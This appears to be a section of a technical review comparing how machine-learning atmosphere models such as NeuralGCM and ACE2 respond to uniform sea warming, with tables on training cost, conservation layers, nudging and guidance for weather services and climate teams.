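Climate researchers have a standard test for this. They run an atmosphere model over several past decades with observed sea surface temperatures, then repeat the run with the sea warmer by the same amount everywhere, often 4°C. The response of any quantity $X$ per degree is

$$r=\frac{\overline{X}_{\text{warm}}-\overline{X}_{\text{control}}}{\Delta T_{\text{sea}}}$$

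If the air near the ground warms by 4.2°C on average when the sea warms by 4°C, $r$ is 1.05. Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, call this test a fundamental benchmark in climate change research. The test is simpler than real climate change, in which the sea warms unevenly and carbon dioxide also affects the air directly.

Nobody has observed the warmer climate, so researchers compare the forecasts with physics-based climate models. These models agree that land warms more than sea, rainfall increases, and air high above the tropics warms about twice as much as the surface. This extra warming occurs because warmer air carries more water vapour, which releases more heat when it condenses.

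Sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2°C from year to year. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats warming of 3 or 4°C as out of distribution.

### How NeuralGCM responds

Chen and colleagues tested the hybrid model NeuralGCM. Its developers had already found that it responded sensibly to 1 and 2°C of sea warming but differed clearly from physics-based models at 4°C. The developers' results came from single runs, in which natural variability can hide a response or be mistaken for one.

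Chen and colleagues used the version trained on satellite rainfall, with a 2.8° grid and the global average surface pressure held constant. They simulated 1979–2014 three times with the sea 2°C warmer and three times with it 4°C warmer. They also ran 20 one-year simulations at each of 1, 2, 3 and 4°C of warming. They compared the results with those of seven physics-based models.

| Model and length of run | Sea warming (°C) | Air warming near the surface (°C per °C) | Extra rainfall (% per °C) |
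|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, 36 years | 4 | 1.05 | 3.4 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | 2 | 0.97 | 4.2 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | 4 | 0.75 | 4.1 |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 1 | 1.01 | 3.8 |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 2 | 0.94 | 3.8 |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 3 | 0.89 | 3.8 |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 4 | 0.89 | 3.7 |

NeuralGCM's rainfall response is slightly too strong but steady, while its temperature response weakens as the sea gets warmer. In the long runs, the first 2°C of sea warming raises the air temperature by 1.9°C, and the next 2°C adds only about 1.1°C. Chen and colleagues average the long runs to get 0.86, which they describe as close to the physics-based models, but averaging obscures the decline. They attribute the weak warming to missing land feedbacks. Those feedbacks are also missing at 2°C, where the response is nearly right, so their absence does not easily explain the weakening.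 A likelier cause is that the network was not trained on such warm seas, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

The errors are larger at higher altitudes. Between the ground and 100 hPa, NeuralGCM's pattern of warming has a correlation of 0.62 with that of the physics-based models. Including the air above 100 hPa lowers the correlation to 0.39. NeuralGCM cools the tropical lower stratosphere too much and warms the air above the 250 hPa level too much outside the tropics.

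Chen and colleagues suspect that NeuralGCM's network learned a misleading correlation between surface warming and stratospheric cooling. In recent decades the surface warmed while the lower stratosphere cooled, mainly because carbon dioxide rose and ozone fell. NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input, so its network could link the cooling only to the warmer surface. When researchers warm only the sea, the model's stratosphere cools too. Training also compared the model with ERA5 at only four stratospheric levels.

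The solver does not prevent this error. Much of the excess cooling occurs as tropical air rises and expands. The solver calculates this cooling, but heating from the network partly drives the rising motion.

NeuralGCM's winds also respond incorrectly to warming. In the physics-based models, the westerly jets of both hemispheres move about 0.38° of latitude towards the poles per degree of warming. In NeuralGCM, the northern jet moves by 0.20°, which is not statistically significant, and the southern jet moves 0.64° towards the equator. Because jets steer storms, this error would affect forecasts of regional rainfall in a warmer climate.

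### Changes within the observed range

NeuralGCM does better when sea temperatures change by amounts found in the archive. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, is a useful test because it alters winter weather across much of the world. For strong El Niño winters, NeuralGCM's pattern of rainfall changes had a correlation of 0.91 with observations, compared with an average of 0.84 for the physics-based models. However, it exaggerated the differences between the effects of El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña.

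Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity*, used this sensitivity to the sea to forecast whole cyclone seasons. NeuralGCM has no ocean model, so they assumed that any departure from normal on 1 July would persist:

$$T_{\text{sea}}(t)=T_{\text{normal}}(t)+\left[T_{\text{sea}}(t_0)-T_{\text{normal}}(t_0)\right]$$

The forecasts, 20 for each year from 1990 to 2023, used the deterministic 1.4° version, which simulates 100 days in about eight minutes on one graphics processor. If part of the Atlantic is 0.5°C warmer than normal at the start of a forecast, $t_0$, it stays 0.5°C warmer until November.

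Forecast and observed cyclone counts correlated at about 0.7 in both the North Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. The forecasts therefore accounted for about half of the year-to-year variation, which is comparable to the skill of existing physics-based models. For monthly averages of large-scale conditions such as wind and pressure, NeuralGCM was generally less skilful than ECMWF's seasonal system, which includes an ocean model.

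Most of these seasons fall within the network's training period, which ended in 2017. This overlap matters less than it would for a model trained on whole seasons, because NeuralGCM was trained on forecasts of at most five days. About 1.5% of the runs became unstable in the tropics, compared with about 10% for the version that uses random numbers. Zhang and colleagues replaced the failed runs with long-term average conditions.

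A model can make skilful seasonal forecasts without a solver. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kent and others in which the purely learned model ACE2, started in November with the same assumption about the sea, skilfully reproduced El Niño's effects on the following winter's weather. ACE2 may do less well in extreme seasons outside its training data.

Other researchers have simulated individual heatwaves in warmer or cooler climates. According to Chen and colleagues, Duan and others used NeuralGCM to simulate the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave in the climate of 2050, about 1.4°C warmer than 1995–2014. Jiménez-Esteve and others removed an estimated 1.3°C of human-caused warming from four heatwaves. Chen and colleagues note that changes of this size may still lie within the range of the training data. No observations exist to check either the warmer or the cooler simulations.

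### Does the solver deserve the credit?

Zhang and Merlis also warmed the sea by 2°C. Chen and colleagues summarise that study as emphasising the role of the dynamical core in keeping NeuralGCM's response realistic. This is plausible because the core computes heat transport from sea to land with equations that hold in any climate. If the core is the main reason, models without one should do worse.

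*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) tests models under a warmer climate. Six groups submitted eight models, two of them versions of NeuralGCM. The rules required training on ERA5 for 1979–2014 and excluded carbon dioxide as an input. The groups then ran their models with the sea 2 and 4°C warmer, and Henn and colleagues compared the results with those of GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model with results available for 4°C.

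| Model | Physics solver? | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Yes | Close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | No | Close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | No | Widespread warming, but nothing extra over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 | No | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

DLESyM, a purely learned model, produces a realistic pattern of surface warming, so a solver is not essential for this. However, these networks need a sea temperature at every point, including on land. DLESyM's developers fill in the land points by interpolating between the seas on either side, and in this experiment they raised those values too. The warmer inputs over land may have helped the model, although it also receives a land–sea map from which it can learn to ignore them. The developers of ArchesWeather,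 cBottle and MD-1.5 instead used fixed values over land, which may have limited the warming there.

The treatment of land cannot fully explain the differences between models, because ACE2.1 cooled the land and NeuralGCM warmed it even though both combine the sea temperatures with separate land values. This comparison is stronger evidence for the solver's role than the rest of the table, but the two models differ in many other ways. A cleaner test, which AIMIP did not include, would warm the sea under two copies of NeuralGCM, one trained with the solver and one without.

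NeuralGCM's good result at 4°C also seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding of weak warming. AIMIP used a newly trained version with a separate output for temperature two metres above the ground, whereas Chen and colleagues measured temperature at 1000 hPa in an older version. Both versions use the same kind of solver, so the difference in results suggests that the response depends on details of training as well as on the solver.

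ACE2.1's failure also suggests a limit of hard constraints. Henn and colleagues do not list removing the conservation corrections among the changes they made to ACE2, so ACE2.1 presumably still has them. The corrections would not necessarily stop the land from cooling while the sea warms, because that error need not change the total mass of air or unbalance the water budget.

Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, measured how much five of the AIMIP models disagreed. With the sea 2°C warmer, the models' land temperatures typically differed from their average by 1.19°C, up from 0.85°C (a variance of 1.42 K², up from 0.73 K²). When they resampled the years and left out one model at a time, the warmer-sea variance ranged from 0.78 to 1.70 K², so the increase may depend heavily on a single model. The five runs of ACE2.1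 also diverged.

Five physics-based models already had a variance of 2.18 K² in the present climate. The learned models agree more closely there partly because they are all trained to reproduce ERA5, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them would be right in a warmer climate.

### ACE2 and NeuralGCM on the warming so far

Researchers can also check whether a model reproduces the warming already observed. Two studies led from the University of Chicago did this with the original ACE2 and the 2.8° deterministic NeuralGCM. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) examined temperature and humidity, and *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator* (Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2025) examined winds and waves.

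Both studies ran each model 37 times from start dates spread through 1980, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice. A model passed the test for 1981 to 2014 trends if the ERA5 trend fell within the middle 90% of trends from its runs. A model whose runs differ widely passes this test more easily.

| Feature | ACE2 | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|
| Faster warming in the Arctic | Reproduced | Reproduced |
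| Warming at 850 hPa in the tropics | Reproduced | Too strong |
| Warming high above the tropics | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Warming at different heights, northern midlatitudes | Best of all models | Less accurate |
| Trend in the year's hottest day, western Europe | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| The same, US Midwest | Not reproduced | Reproduced |
| The same, US Southwest | Not reproduced | Too weak |
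| Large-scale tropical waves | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| 28-month reversal of winds above the equator | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |

ACE2 was more accurate than NeuralGCM for average temperatures but less accurate for heat extremes in the Midwest. Rucker and colleagues found ACE2's lead surprising, since one might expect NeuralGCM's dynamical core to help with temperatures well above the ground. Both models did better than the physics-based models high above the tropics, where the physics-based models warm too much. Neither reproduced the drying of arid regions, though they generally came closer than the physics-based models. The Arctic result is weaker evidence of skill than it appears, because much of it follows from the observed sea ice and sea temperatures given to the models.

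Both models failed to reproduce the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which winds in the tropical stratosphere switch between easterly and westterly over a cycle of about 28 months. ACE2's winds varied by about the right amount but without a regular rhythm. Even with its solver, NeuralGCM produced runs that settled into either mostly easterly or mostly westerly winds, often depending on the wind at the start. Baxter and colleagues suggest that training on forecasts of hours to days partly caused these failures, because such a slow change hardly affects the loss.

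This is the closest available comparison of a learned model with conservation corrections and a hybrid on the same task, but the two models differ in more than the solver.

| | ACE2 | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal grid | 1° | 2.8° |
| Vertical layers | 8 | 32 |
| Carbon dioxide as an input | Yes | No |
| ERA5 training years | 1940–1995, 2011–2019, 2021–2022 | 1979–2017 |
| Length of training forecasts | 6 hours | 6 hours to 5 days |
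| Conservation | Corrections for dry air and water | Solver, with average surface pressure fixed |

ACE2's developers also chose their final version by its error in five-year averages, which favours a good long-term climate.

The carbon dioxide input may matter most for the trends. Carbon dioxide rose steadily through the period, so its concentration indicates how far the warming should have progressed. In AIMIP, where neither model had this input and both had to train within the same years, the order was reversed. NeuralGCM followed the faster warming of 2015–2024 more closely, while ACE2.1 underestimated it and also had difficulty reproducing the trend in its own training period. Henn and colleagues think the missing carbon dioxide input is the likely reason.

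Adding carbon dioxide as an input lets a network identify the year and memorise when events such as major El Niños happened, because the concentration rises every year. AIMIP excluded carbon dioxide for this reason.

### Inputs and training data that cover warmer climates

A developer can also choose inputs that change less as the climate warms. Air at 25°C and 1000 hPa with a relative humidity of 80% holds about 16 g of water vapour per kilogram. At 29°C and the same relative humidity, it holds about 20 g. If the training data stop at 18 g, a network that receives the amount of vapour must extrapolate. A network that receives relative humidity,

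$$\text{RH}=\frac{e}{e_s(T)}$$

still receives 80%. Here $e$ is the pressure of the vapour and $e_s$ is the highest pressure it can normally reach at temperature $T$. This is an architectural prior applied to the inputs, since the developer uses a known law to convert an unfamiliar state into a familiar one.

Tom Beucler and others proposed this approach in 2024 for networks that represent small-scale processes. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on cyclone seasons, report that it helped networks trained on physics-model output work across different climates. But the developer has to find a suitable replacement for every input that shifts. The right output may also change, because the same relative humidity can produce heavier rain and more heating in warmer air, so the network still needs some information about temperature.

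A network trained only on the present climate can sometimes stay accurate in a warmer one. In *A decadal hybrid GCM simulation using deep-learning-based cloud and convection parameterization*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the present climate and ran it inside a global physics model for a decade of warmer climate. It performed as well as or better than CAM5, a conventional model. According to a summary by the US laboratory PNNL (2026), the sea was 4°C warmer and accuracy was no worse than in the present climate. Han, Zhang and colleagues believe that no earlier learned parameterisation had done this in a running model without training data from a warmer climate.

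This result at 4°C is better than NeuralGCM's in the tests by Chen and colleagues. One possible reason is that Han and colleagues' network replaced only the cloud and convection formulas, whereas NeuralGCM's replaces every process outside the solver. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because Han and colleagues judged their model against a more detailed physics model, while Chen and colleagues judged NeuralGCM against an average of seven other models.

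The most direct remedy is to train on physics-model simulations of warmer climates. Beucler and colleagues describe a version of ACE2 trained on simulations with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. It reproduced a climate with tripled carbon dioxide, including changes in extreme rainfall, but this only required interpolating between the climates it was trained on. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, the model's atmosphere reached its new equilibrium in about 90 days, although the ocean beneath it should have delayed the warming.

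In those training simulations, a warm sea always came with high carbon dioxide, so the network could not learn their separate effects. The developers therefore added simulations in which the sea warmed gradually while carbon dioxide varied at random. The new model separated the two effects better, even for combinations withheld from training, and needed about 25% fewer training samples than either of two earlier versions. It also has ACE2's later energy correction, which may explain some of the improvement.

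A network trained on a physics model's simulations learns that model's errors, just as one trained on reanalysis learns the errors in the reanalysis. Tests on withheld simulations can show how closely the network imitates the model, but physics-based models differ in how much warming they predict.

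## Choosing a route: control, cost and accuracy

No test has yet ranked all the routes on the same weather or the same warmer climate, so developers have to choose partly by cost and partly by how much control each route gives them. Control here means being able to guarantee that a physical law holds, to change the law or the formula that represents it after training, and to trace a forecast error to its cause.

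### What a developer can guarantee and change

Only conservation layers guarantee that the finished forecast conserves a global total. A solver can guarantee conservation at most in the part of the calculation it performs, and the other routes add no guarantee.

Guaranteeing that a model obeys a physical law does not necessarily make its predictions more accurate. In chemistry, *A systematic comparison of hard- and soft-constrained physics-informed molecular machine learning* (2026) reports that hard and soft constraints gave about equally accurate predictions in an earlier experiment, but only the hard constraint satisfied the law exactly. The paper also predicts that hard constraints will be more difficult to train.

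A developer can edit or remove a conservation layer in minutes, because it is a short formula outside the network. But doing so after training can make the forecasts less accurate, because the network has adapted to the layer. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the corrector in ACE2 networks trained with it, the one-day error in 500 hPa height roughly doubled. In a much simpler system, a heat equation, networks trained with a correction had 27 times the error of networks trained without one when both ran uncorrected.

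Adding a correction after training gave mixed results. In ACE2 networks trained without the air and water corrections, switching them on improved rainfall forecasts at every lead time tested, from one to 30 days. In a later version, adding the energy correction to networks trained without it changed one-day height errors by less than 0.1% but raised 30-day rainfall errors by 7–10%. The energy results average only four start dates, but they are a good reason to retrain after changing a conservation law.

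Changing a loss penalty means fine-tuning the network again, and NeuralGCM needs a new network for each grid. Nudging is the easiest method to change, because its strength, scales and levels are settings in the physics model. Separovic and colleagues point out that a weather service can also plug in a new learned model with little technical work. Developers can still change the physics model's formulas too, which allowed ECMWF to test whether nudging hides the effects of such changes.

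### ECMWF's entrainment test

A rising column of cloudy air draws in drier air from around it, which dilutes and weakens it. This process is called entrainment, and the convection formula in the IFS includes a rate for it. When Polichtchouk and colleagues doubled that rate, the model organised groups of thunderstorms more realistically, but its large-scale forecasts got worse, especially in the tropics.

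They ran forecasts from every day of December 2025 at the ordinary and doubled rates, with and without nudging. They compared the two rates separately for the nudged and free-running forecasts.

Nudging roughly halved the increase in upper-air temperature and wind errors, but made little difference to the increase in dew-point errors near the ground. The improvement in thunderstorm organisation remained with nudging.

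Relaxation alone could have removed much more of the damage. Suppose the altered formula adds error at a steady rate, and the model's own physics would remove an error over a time $T$. With a nudging time $\tau$ of 12 hours, the error levels off at this fraction of its free-running value:

$$\frac{e_{\text{nudged}}}{e_{\text{free}}}=\frac{\tau}{T+\tau}$$

If $T$ is five days, only one eleventh of the error remains. Half remains only if the model removes errors as fast as nudging does. A likelier explanation is that much of the damage is in features or variables that nudging does not correct, such as features smaller than 2,000 km. Polichtchouk and colleagues note that humidity and the heating from condensation still evolve freely, so they keep disturbing the large-scale flow. This would also explain the dew-point result.

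If nudging halves the damage from a bad change, users get a better forecast, but developers have a smaller rise in error to detect. Suppose the change raises errors by 2% in the free-running model and 1% in the nudged one. If chance differences between runs stay the same size, detecting it in the nudged model takes four times as many forecasts, or 124 instead of 31. The true factor may be smaller, because nudging keeps both runs close to the same learned forecast and so probably reduces the chance differences as well. But a fault missed this way would have its full effect if the service ever switched nudging off.

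This test covered one large change over one month. Polichtchouk and colleagues warn that nudging could damp the signal of a smaller change, or of one that acts mainly on large scales. They recommend that physics developers keep testing without nudging, as ECMWF already does.

### How a conservation layer can hide a fault completely

Nudging halved the visible damage, but a layer that rescales rainfall can hide an error entirely. If the water budget requires 3.4 units of rain and the network predicts 1.7, the layer doubles the prediction. The output is then the same as if the network had predicted 3.4 in the same pattern. A loss calculated from this corrected output is also the same, so training won't correct the network's error.

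*Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (Chapman, Schreck and Sha, 2026) describes this happening while the climate emulator CAMulator was being fine-tuned with a layer that closed the water budget at every step. Over 18 passes through the training data, the layer's correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. The network's raw rainfall went from 4% too low to almost 20% too low. The corrected rainfall went from 1.7% too low to 0.5% too low, so anyone checking only the corrected output would have concluded that the model was improving.

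Chapman and colleagues fixed the problem by calculating the training loss from the raw rainfall and adding a penalty on the size of the correction, while keeping the layer for the final output. The correction fell below 1% within one further pass and stayed near zero for the next 64. In a separate test of the four combinations of the two changes, either change alone prevented the problem. They ran each combination only once and did not show that the corrected forecasts had become worse, but the experiment shows that a hard and a soft constraint can work well together.

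If developers record the size of the correction, it at least shows which budget is failing. A loss penalty or a transport layer leaves no such record when the model runs, so developers can only find out what it did by training a second network without it. In NeuralGCM, developers can separate the solver's contribution from the network's, but they can't trace an error specifically to clouds, radiation or turbulence because one network represents all three together.

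### What each route costs

If a developer is already training a network, adding conservation layers takes little extra computing time. On 32 NVIDIA A100 processors, Sha and colleagues needed 60 minutes for each pass through the data with the layers and 50 without. Over the 170 passes of the first training stage, that is 7.1 days instead of 5.9. In the final stage, where one pass took 14–16 hours, the difference was slight.

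According to Kasteleyn and colleagues, NeuralGCM takes about six times as much computing to train as GraphCast. That ratio fits the finest version of NeuralGCM, which has a 0.7° grid. *GraphCast* (2022) reports about four weeks of training on 32 of Google's TPU processors, or about 896 processor-days. Kochkov and colleagues trained the 0.7° NeuralGCM on 256 TPUs for three weeks, or 5,376 processor-days, though its grid has about an eighth as many cells as GraphCast's. But the 2.8° version took only 16 processor-days, so training through a solver does not always take much computing.

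*Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) converts published training costs into days on one V100, an older NVIDIA processor.

| Model | Training cost (V100-days) |
|---|---|
| U-Cast | 41 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 45 |
| GenCast | 960 |
| GraphCast | 2,688 |
| NeuralGCM ensemble | 7,680 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 14,293 |

The conversions are rough, but FourCastNet 3, which has no solver, cost almost twice as much as the NeuralGCM ensemble.

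Nudging increases the computation needed to run the IFS by about 13%. Using a fixed upper limit instead of a moving tropopause would cut the increase to 2.5% but reduce accuracy in the tropics. Interpolating from a standard learned model's pressure levels at every step would raise the increase to 25–30%.

The physics model itself takes more computing time than the nudging. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) cites an ECMWF figure of about 30 minutes on 128 supercomputer nodes for a ten-day forecast. At that rate, nudging adds about four minutes. GraphCast takes about four minutes to produce a complete 15-day forecast on a single graphics processor. A service that already runs a physics model needs only the extra minutes of computing, but anyone else would have to acquire and maintain the model.

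### The routes compared

The table uses PARADIS, from Pereira and colleagues, as the example of transport built into the network, and the corrected FuXi and ACE2 as examples of conservation layers. GraphCast fine-tuned with the adjusted squared error represents physics in the loss, and NeuralGCM represents a network inside a solver. The nudging column combines ECMWF's tests with Canada's operational system. The accuracy results can't be used to rank the routes because they have different dates and baselines.

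| | Transport in the network | Conservation layers | Adjusted loss | Network inside a solver | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None on totals | Global air, water and energy, up to rounding | None | Solver's part only; users had to fix average pressure | None added; nudging supplies heat without a physical source |
| Control | Removing transport required retraining | Switching off ACE2's corrector doubled one-day height error | Changes require fine-tuning | Separate network for each grid | ECMWF changed a convection formula without retraining |
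| Accuracy | 500 hPa height 6% better than GraphCast at one day, 2% worse at ten | Far less false drizzle; other gains from day four | More realistic storm strength | Close to GraphCast for the first few days | 12–18 hours gained, up to 1.5 days in the tropics |
| Consistency | More realistic fine detail than GraphCast | Budgets close; blur unchanged | Effective resolution of 160 km, from 1,250 km | Energy spectrum hardly changes with lead time | Energy spectrum almost the same as the IFS's |
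| Cost | About a third of the network's parameters | First training stage a fifth slower | 26 days on one processor | Six times GraphCast's training at 0.7° | 13% on top of a full physics model |
| Maturity | Canada planned to adopt it by the end of 2026 | Research forecasts and climate emulators | Under test in Canada for 84-hour forecasts | Pilot forecasts of India's 2025 monsoon | Operational in Canada since May 2026 |

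### A national service with an existing model

A weather service that already runs a good physics model should probably start with nudging, which keeps that model's full set of output variables. The service's forecasters and customers depend on output that learned models do not provide. According to Corbeil and colleagues, Canada's physics model produces more than 100 variables every hour on 84 levels, while its learned model produces 11 variables every six hours, with 13 levels in the atmosphere.

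A weather service still needs enough graphics processors to adapt a learned model to its own analyses. In 2024, the Canadian service's processors had 40 gigabytes of memory each. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) reports that a straightforward program needed more than that to train on a single six-hour step. The developers fit training into the available memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and by moving data into the computer's main memory. The Canadian service has since been upgrading from 16 A100s to 216 newer H100s.

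Nudging combines well with the adjusted loss for short forecasts. Canada's standard nudging hardly improves the first three days because it steers only the largest scales. The adjusted loss produces a sharper learned forecast, which can steer smaller scales too. In tests by Separovic and colleagues, this combination reduced errors against weather balloons by 5–15% on days two to five, compared with the physics model alone. It did worse than standard nudging at longer range, so a service would want different steering forecasts for short and longer ranges. Canada aims to extend nudging to its regional models in 2027 and its global ensemble in 2028.

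Conservation layers in the steering network would add less. ECMWF's nudging passes on neither surface pressure nor humidity, so corrections to air and water mass would not directly reach the physics model. An energy correction could reach it, because nudging passes on the global average temperature.

Environment and Climate Change Canada compared its hybrid with the existing system for more than a year before launch. After launch, a service should keep some free-running forecasts and test every change to the physics with and without nudging. It should also score the learned forecast on its own. If that forecast is better for the products people use most, as the AIFS already is for rainfall and near-surface temperature, the service should issue those products directly from the learned model. If nudging stops improving on the free-running model, the steering network probably needs retraining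 on newer analyses.

### A research group with one year of computing time

A group with one A100 for a year has about 730 V100-days of computing. On that A100, training GraphCast from scratch would take almost four years, and training the NeuralGCM ensemble would take more than ten. The group could instead fine-tune a published model with the adjusted loss, which took Subich and colleagues 26 days on one processor.

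It should also run a control with the same extra training and the ordinary loss, which doubles the computing time. In the GraphCast experiment, extra training alone produced most of the improvement in 500 hPa height forecasts. A pair of runs takes 52 days, so a year allows seven pairs, enough to show how much results vary by chance. If the control improves as much as the adjusted version, the results don't justify using the new loss.

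Conservation layers would be more practical to test on a smaller network. Repeating just the first stage of both FuXi runs would take about 416 days on one A100. With a network that needs as little compute as *U-Cast*, which takes about 20 days, the group could train one version without layers, one with only the limits at zero and one with all the corrections, and repeat each five times. This would help show how much of the improvement in FuXi's rainfall forecasts came from conservation.

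The layers and the adjusted loss should also combine well, since the layers correct totals and the loss reduces blur, but nobody appears to have tested them together. The group would need to treat rainfall separately, because the adjusted loss made short-range rainfall forecasts worse.

A small solver-based model is also feasible to train. The 2.8° NeuralGCM would take about 24 days on an A100, assuming one TPU is equivalent to three V100s, as GraphCast's figures imply. It would suit a study of how a network and a solver interact, but its grid is too coarse for local forecasts.

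### A team making multi-decade climate runs

Nudging is no use for simulations that span decades, because no learned forecast is skilful enough to steer a model for that long. The realistic choices are an emulator with conservation layers, such as ACE2, or a coarse version of NeuralGCM with its average surface pressure held constant.

If the team wants to study rising carbon dioxide, it should choose an emulator trained on physics-model simulations with different concentrations, since NeuralGCM has no input for the gas. For present-day variability, or a sea up to about 2°C warmer, NeuralGCM is a reasonable alternative. At the rate Kochkov and colleagues report, simulating 40 years on one TPU core takes about an hour with the 2.8° version, five hours at 1.4° and two days at 0.7°. At 2.8°, a team can therefore run dozens of full-length simulations and count the failures before relying on any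 of them.

For an ACE2-style emulator, the conservation layers are worth a small loss of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained and ran a model without them, it predicted negative rainfall over a third of the globe within three days. Rainfall errors over 30 days were 1.75% higher with the layers, which matters little to a team interested in averages over decades.

The team should combine the layers with a loss on the raw output, and record every correction during the simulation. Chapman and colleagues found that a year of output from CAM6, the physics model that CAMulator imitates, needed an average rainfall correction of only 0.02%, although single steps typically varied by about 2%. A correction of 3% at one step is therefore normal, but an average of 3% over a year means that the network is not conserving water. The global sums also need more than 16-bit precision, which introduced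 errors of up to 0.5%.

Even if the corrections are small, the emulator may not respond properly to warming, so the team should also raise the sea temperature and compare the results with those of several physics-based models. If the land cools, as it did in ACE2.1, the emulator is unsuitable for studying a warmer climate even if its budgets close exactly.
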